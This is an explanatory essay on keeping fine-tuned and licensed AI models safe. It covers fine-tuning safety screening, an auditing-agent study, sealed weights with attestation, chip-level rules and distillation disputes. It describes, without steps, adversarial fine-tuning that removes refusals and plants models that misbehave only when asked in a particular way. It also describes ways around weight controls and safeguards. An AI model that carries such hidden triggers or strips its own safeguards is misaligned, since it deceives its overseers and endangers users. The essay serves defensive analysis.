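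In OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning, the customer chooses a model and uploads at least ten examples. OpenAI trains the model and then tests it in 13 categories of harm, including violence, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, the company blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. A customer whose model passes can send requests to it but never receives the altered weights.

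The message about failed categories helps honest customers correct their data, but it could also help dishonest ones adjust their next attempt. No category is specifically about chemical or biological weapons, although the one on illegal acts presumably partly covers them.

The tests sometimes fail harmless models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer complained that a model for planning data analysis had failed. A model retrained on an older dataset that had previously passed also failed. The reply said OpenAI had made a change to stop this happening again. One complaint doesn't show how common such errors are.

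OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o for its current customers in 2026. A business that wants a customised model may now have more reason to download an open one and modify it, and nobody will test the modified version.

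### How many harmful jobs the screening catches

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured how well a supplier could detect harmful fine-tuning before letting the customer use the fine-tuned model. They gave an AI auditor access to the training data and to the model before and after fine-tuning. The auditor investigated each fine-tuning job and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10.

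The researchers tested the auditor on 13 models they had made through OpenAI's service. They had altered eight using published attacks and fine-tuned five for harmless purposes, such as working in Kashmiri. The eight harmful models had got past OpenAI's existing defences. Every training example in the harmful sets looked innocent on its own, so an ordinary content filter missed them.

The table shows how many of the harmful jobs the auditor caught when the researchers set the threshold to allow 1 per cent false alarms.

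| What the auditor could use | Harmful jobs caught |
|---|---|
| A standard test of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The data, both models and the standard test | 35.6% |
| The data, both models and a test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| The same, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The standard test did badly because some of the altered models misbehave only when the user asks in a particular way. An auditor who has seen the training data can often identify that way of asking, but an inspector visiting the holder of licensed weights would normally have only the model.

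These percentages could easily change with a different setup or more audits. Removing only the ability to run code from the setup in the last row cut the detection rate to 4.2 per cent. The false-alarm rate comes from 20 audits of each of five harmless models, so 1 per cent is a single audit. Some of the false alarms may have been reasonable, since harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The attacks tested were unusually hard to detect, and a supplier would probably catch a larger share of cruder ones, but future attackers could design their data to mislead an auditor.

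In the earlier example of a cloud company with 100,000 fine-tuning jobs a month, 100 of them harmful, this auditor would flag

100 × 0.562 ≈ 56 harmful jobs and 99,900 × 0.01 = 999 harmless ones.

Only about 5 per cent of the flagged jobs would be harmful, but a large company could have staff review a thousand cases a month and hold back each model until its review was finished. The other 44 harmful jobs would get through. The supplier could still catch some of them later by monitoring the requests that customers send to the finished models.

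### Who the customers are and what they do

Suppliers seem to be worse at screening customers than at screening models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese laboratories had used Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of the company's regional restrictions. Customers can also go through intermediaries. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes resellers that automatically disguise information about their users, and a grey market in proxies known as "transfer stations". These intermediaries play much the same role as the trading companies that forward chips to a forbidden buyer.

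Monitoring what customers do has produced better results. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance of dissidents, weapons development and biological misuse. The report covers only the most notable cases, so it can't show what share of misuse Anthropic catches. But if these users had been running a downloaded model, its developer would have learned about few of these cases, if any, and could not have cut anyone off.

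Investigators also need records that go back far enough. OpenAI's main interface for programmers stores the model's responses for 30 days by default. Someone looking into an incident three months later would depend on whatever other records the company or the customer had kept.

A hosted supplier can also withdraw a model altogether, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. A contract with an individual customer could likewise require long notice for commercial changes and none for a serious breach.

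### Encrypted weights on the customer's premises

Some customers can't send their data to a supplier's computers. For them, the supplier could deliver the weights in sealed form. Suppose it licenses a model to a hospital in Munich that has two servers with eight AI chips each.

The supplier encrypts the weights file and sends it to the hospital, but keeps the key. Copies of the file are useless without the key. The hospital starts a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner can't read, and loads a program that the supplier has approved into it.

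Next, the processor has to prove what program it is running, a step called attestation. The supplier's key server sends a random number. The processor calculates a checksum of the loaded program, combines it with the random number and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the chip. The signature shows that the result comes from a genuine chip, and the random number shows that it isn't a copy of an old one.

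The key server compares the checksum with its list of approved programs. If it finds a match, it sends the key in a form that only that environment can open. The environment then decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering questions.

The approved program determines what the hospital can do with the model. It can keep the supplier's filters on and omit any command for exporting or retraining the weights. Alternatively, it could allow fine-tuning but test whether the new version still refuses harmful requests before anybody uses it. This test would detect most accidental losses of safeguards, but the results for hosted models suggest that a deliberate, well-disguised attack would often pass.

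Finally, the key can expire. If it lasts 30 days, the environment has to prove its state again every month, and the model will stop within 30 days if the supplier stops renewing the key. The environment needs a trustworthy source of time, since the hospital could otherwise turn back the clock. A hospital with no internet connection could bring in each renewal on a portable drive.

Sealed delivery does not prevent every kind of misuse. A user may still trick the model into giving a dangerous answer, and a flaw in the approved program might expose the weights. Researchers with physical access to the machine have also broken hardware protections of this kind. This is a serious limitation because a customer with the servers in its own building always has physical access. A supplier that doubts a customer could insist on putting the servers in an independent company's data centre.

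### Products and performance

Most of the components are already on sale, usually under the name "confidential computing". Cloud companies market it mainly as a way for customers to hide their data from the cloud company, but the same hardware can hide a supplier's weights from the customer. DoNews' *谷歌升级机密计算服务，支持Blackwell GPU与提示词加密* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, reports that in July 2026 Google previewed confidential virtual machines using Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Google also added attestation by an Intel service to a product that lets organisations train models together without showing each other their data.

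Google Distributed Cloud, which has brought Gemini to customers' premises since 2025, is probably the closest product to sealed delivery. It uses Nvidia's confidential computing to protect both the model and the customer's prompts.

The slowdown appears to be small. Zhu and colleagues tested Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024 and found that the confidential mode slowed most language-model queries by less than 7 per cent, and large models processing long texts by almost nothing. Most of the delay came from moving data into and out of the chip. At 7 per cent, a customer that would otherwise need 16 chips would need about 17 (16 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 17.2). These tests measured question answering on older chips. Fine-tuning across many chips could slow down more because it moves more data between them.

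Another Google plan shows how much customers' and suppliers' wishes can differ. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that Google intends to offer Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, a service that local partners run for governments and businesses in Europe and elsewhere. The local operator can run the system for up to 12 months without a connection to Google, and can block updates in extreme cases. Google had not given a launch date as of November 2026. Customers' keys in this system protect their data, so it is not an example of encrypted weights.

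European buyers want this independence so that no foreign company or government can suddenly cut off their access. But a supplier would want to be able to do that to a customer it caught breaking its licence. If a sealed model could run for 12 months between renewals, a customer caught just after a renewal could keep using the model for almost a year.

### What an inspector could check

With ordinary licensed weights, an inspector has to ask whether another copy exists somewhere, and a careful customer can always deny it. If the weights are sealed, the inspector can instead ask several questions whose answers can be checked.

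| Question | Ordinary licensed weights | Sealed weights |
|---|---|---|
| How many usable copies are there? | Search the customer's machines | Count the keys issued and the machines that received them |
| Has anyone altered the model? | Test whichever copy the customer shows | Check the attested program and weights |
| Has anyone opened the machine? | Of little use, since the customer can read the file anyway | Examine seals and chip serial numbers |
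| What has the customer done with it? | Read logs that the customer could have edited | Read logs that the approved program has signed |
| Can the supplier end the use? | Accept a certificate of deletion | Stop renewing the key |

Checking this is much closer to taking an inventory of missiles, because an inspector can find the hospital's two servers and 16 chips, read their serial numbers and look for broken seals. The supplier can do the rest of the monitoring remotely. If a server that has renewed its key every month for a year stops, the supplier can ask why, and visit if the answer is unconvincing.

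The customer also can't keep a clean copy for inspectors and an altered one elsewhere without first breaking the protection, because the second copy would need its own key. Someone who did break it could copy the decrypted weights to another machine and restore the first machine to its original state. A well-made seal might reveal this afterwards, but the supplier couldn't get the weights back.

The benefit therefore depends on how much sealing reduces the chance of a leak. In the earlier example, 40 customers each had a 1 per cent yearly chance of a leak, which gave about an 87 per cent chance of at least one leak within five years. If sealing cut the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the five-year chance would fall to 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 per cent. Both yearly rates are invented, and a weakness shared by every chip of one type could expose many customers at once. Still, a supplier whose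 models become outdated within two years might accept that risk.

### Chips that enforce rules on use

A more ambitious idea is to build the rules into the chip, so that they apply to any model. Gomes favours this approach because it would let developers publish weights while giving governments some control over how people run them. One proposal Gomes discusses, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would attach secure hardware to the chip to check that the chip's work complied with agreed rules. Chips might also keep a signed record of training runs or limit the computing power available for unverified work. They might also allow only one copy of a model to run at a time, which would make it possible to count copies, as it isn't with an ordinary file.

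A limit on computing power would do little to protect safeguards. In the earlier example, fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens took one chip about three hours. A daily limit low enough to prevent that would also stop the chip after three hours of ordinary work. Signed records of training runs look more promising because they could reveal even a tiny fine-tuning job, though not whether its purpose was harmful.

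These rules are a long way from deployment. Congress is still debating whether chips should have to report which country they are in, and enforcing rules on what chips do is much harder. Gomes acknowledges problems with existing hardware, large-scale verification and civil liberties.

Existing hardware may be the biggest of these. If manufacturers built the rules into every new chip from tomorrow, and owners replaced a fifth of today's chips each year, a fifth of today's chips would still be in use after four years. That might be acceptable for a limit on enormous training runs, which need thousands of chips, but one old chip is enough to remove the refusals from a downloaded model. Chip rules would protect safeguards better if suppliers also encrypted the weights so that the model ran only on chips with the rules built in, but the model would then no longer be open.

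Somebody would also have to write the rules. Gomes suggests an international institution with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. Without one, the countries that design the chips would probably decide how everyone else could use them, and a buyer elsewhere might well prefer a slower chip without such controls.

### What the customer gives up

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists benefits of holding a model's weights that people could lose under these arrangements. With the weights, they can work offline, keep sensitive data on their premises and adapt a model to languages its developer has ignored. Defenders can also modify a model during a cyberattack without waiting for a provider.

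Hosted access is worse for privacy than sealed delivery. A hospital using a hosted model sends its patients' notes to another company, which may need to read some of them to detect misuse. With sealed weights, the notes stay in the hospital, and the supplier needs only version numbers, error reports and a count of requests. But the supplier can't see whether a doctor is asking about appendicitis or nerve agents unless the filters report suspicious requests. The hospital and the supplier would have to agree on what the filters could report and who could read the reports.

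Both arrangements hinder research, because some work on how models reason and how to make them safer requires direct access to the weights. NTIA warned in 2024 that restrictions on weights could slow research on safety and bias. A supplier could let researchers run approved experiments inside the sealed environment, but it would then control what they could investigate about its own product. It would be better for an independent body to approve the experiments, if suppliers would accept this.

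The loss of independence is the hardest problem to solve. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. Organisations in other countries have to send their data abroad to use a hosted model. Sealed delivery would keep the data in the customer's country, but the customer would still depend on the supplier for keys, on the chip maker for attestation, and on the governments of both.

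A third party in a neutral country could reduce the dependence by holding the keys and renewing them automatically unless an arbitrator found that the customer had broken the licence. This would protect a hospital from a trade dispute between two governments, but a customer that had removed the safeguards could keep using the model until the arbitrator decided.

If the terms are too burdensome, people will go around them. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. A customer who finds sealed weights too restrictive can also go around them, by downloading an open model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for tiers of release, in which a model's openness depends on how safe it has proved to be. That principle seems right for sealed delivery too,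 because the inconvenience is easier to justify for a model that could help design a pathogen than for one that summarises meetings.

### Copying a model through its answers

Neither hosting nor encryption prevents distillation, the training of a new model on another model's answers. The new model has its own weights, which the original supplier can't lock or recall. For much of 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese laboratories of distillation on a huge scale.

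In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. It later attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. These exchanges peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. A busy company's software could send that many, which is one reason volume alone is a poor way to identify distillation.

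In September the joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI named those four companies along with StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said distillation was core to the companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of distillation that month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depended on abilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalizing those responsible.

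Some of the advisory's details deserve caution. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released only in late September 2025. This may be a drafting error, and it doesn't discredit the rest. Evidence also comes from outside the American companies. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output.

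Chinese critics mostly dispute whether distillation is wrong. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls it a widely adopted technique and sees the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate in itself and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models. It objects to the use of false accounts, against its terms of service, to take a competitor's abilities, and Tian's point about common practice doesn't address that objection.

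The law offers suppliers limited help. Distillation is not illegal, according to Reuters, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not put any of the companies on the Entity List over it. China has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

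Suppliers have therefore turned to technical defences. Zhou reports that Anthropic now prevents users from editing conversation history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. The American agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is less useful. This could be dangerous if the supplier suspects the wrong customer. A hospital that sent an unusual number of requests might receive worse answers without knowing it.

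The defences may be having some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said the defences had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November. But the delay may not have set Z.AI back much, because on 23 November it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

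Distillation also gets around safeguards. Anthropic argues that models copied this way are unlikely to keep the original's protections. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible, since the copy's developer decides what to teach it. The original's refusals are a partial defence. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent gives the copier no answer to train on, so general skills such as programming are probably easier to copy than the most dangerous knowledge.

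A customer with sealed weights could also distil the model, and the supplier might see less of the distillation than with a hosted model. The approved program could limit how many tokens the customer uses. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first complaint would total 16 billion tokens if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. A hospital with 3,000 users, each using 10,000 tokens a day, would take about 530 days to use that many, so a monthly limit could prevent copying on that scale. A company with a million such users would use that many in less than two days, so the supplier would have to look for suspicious patterns instead.
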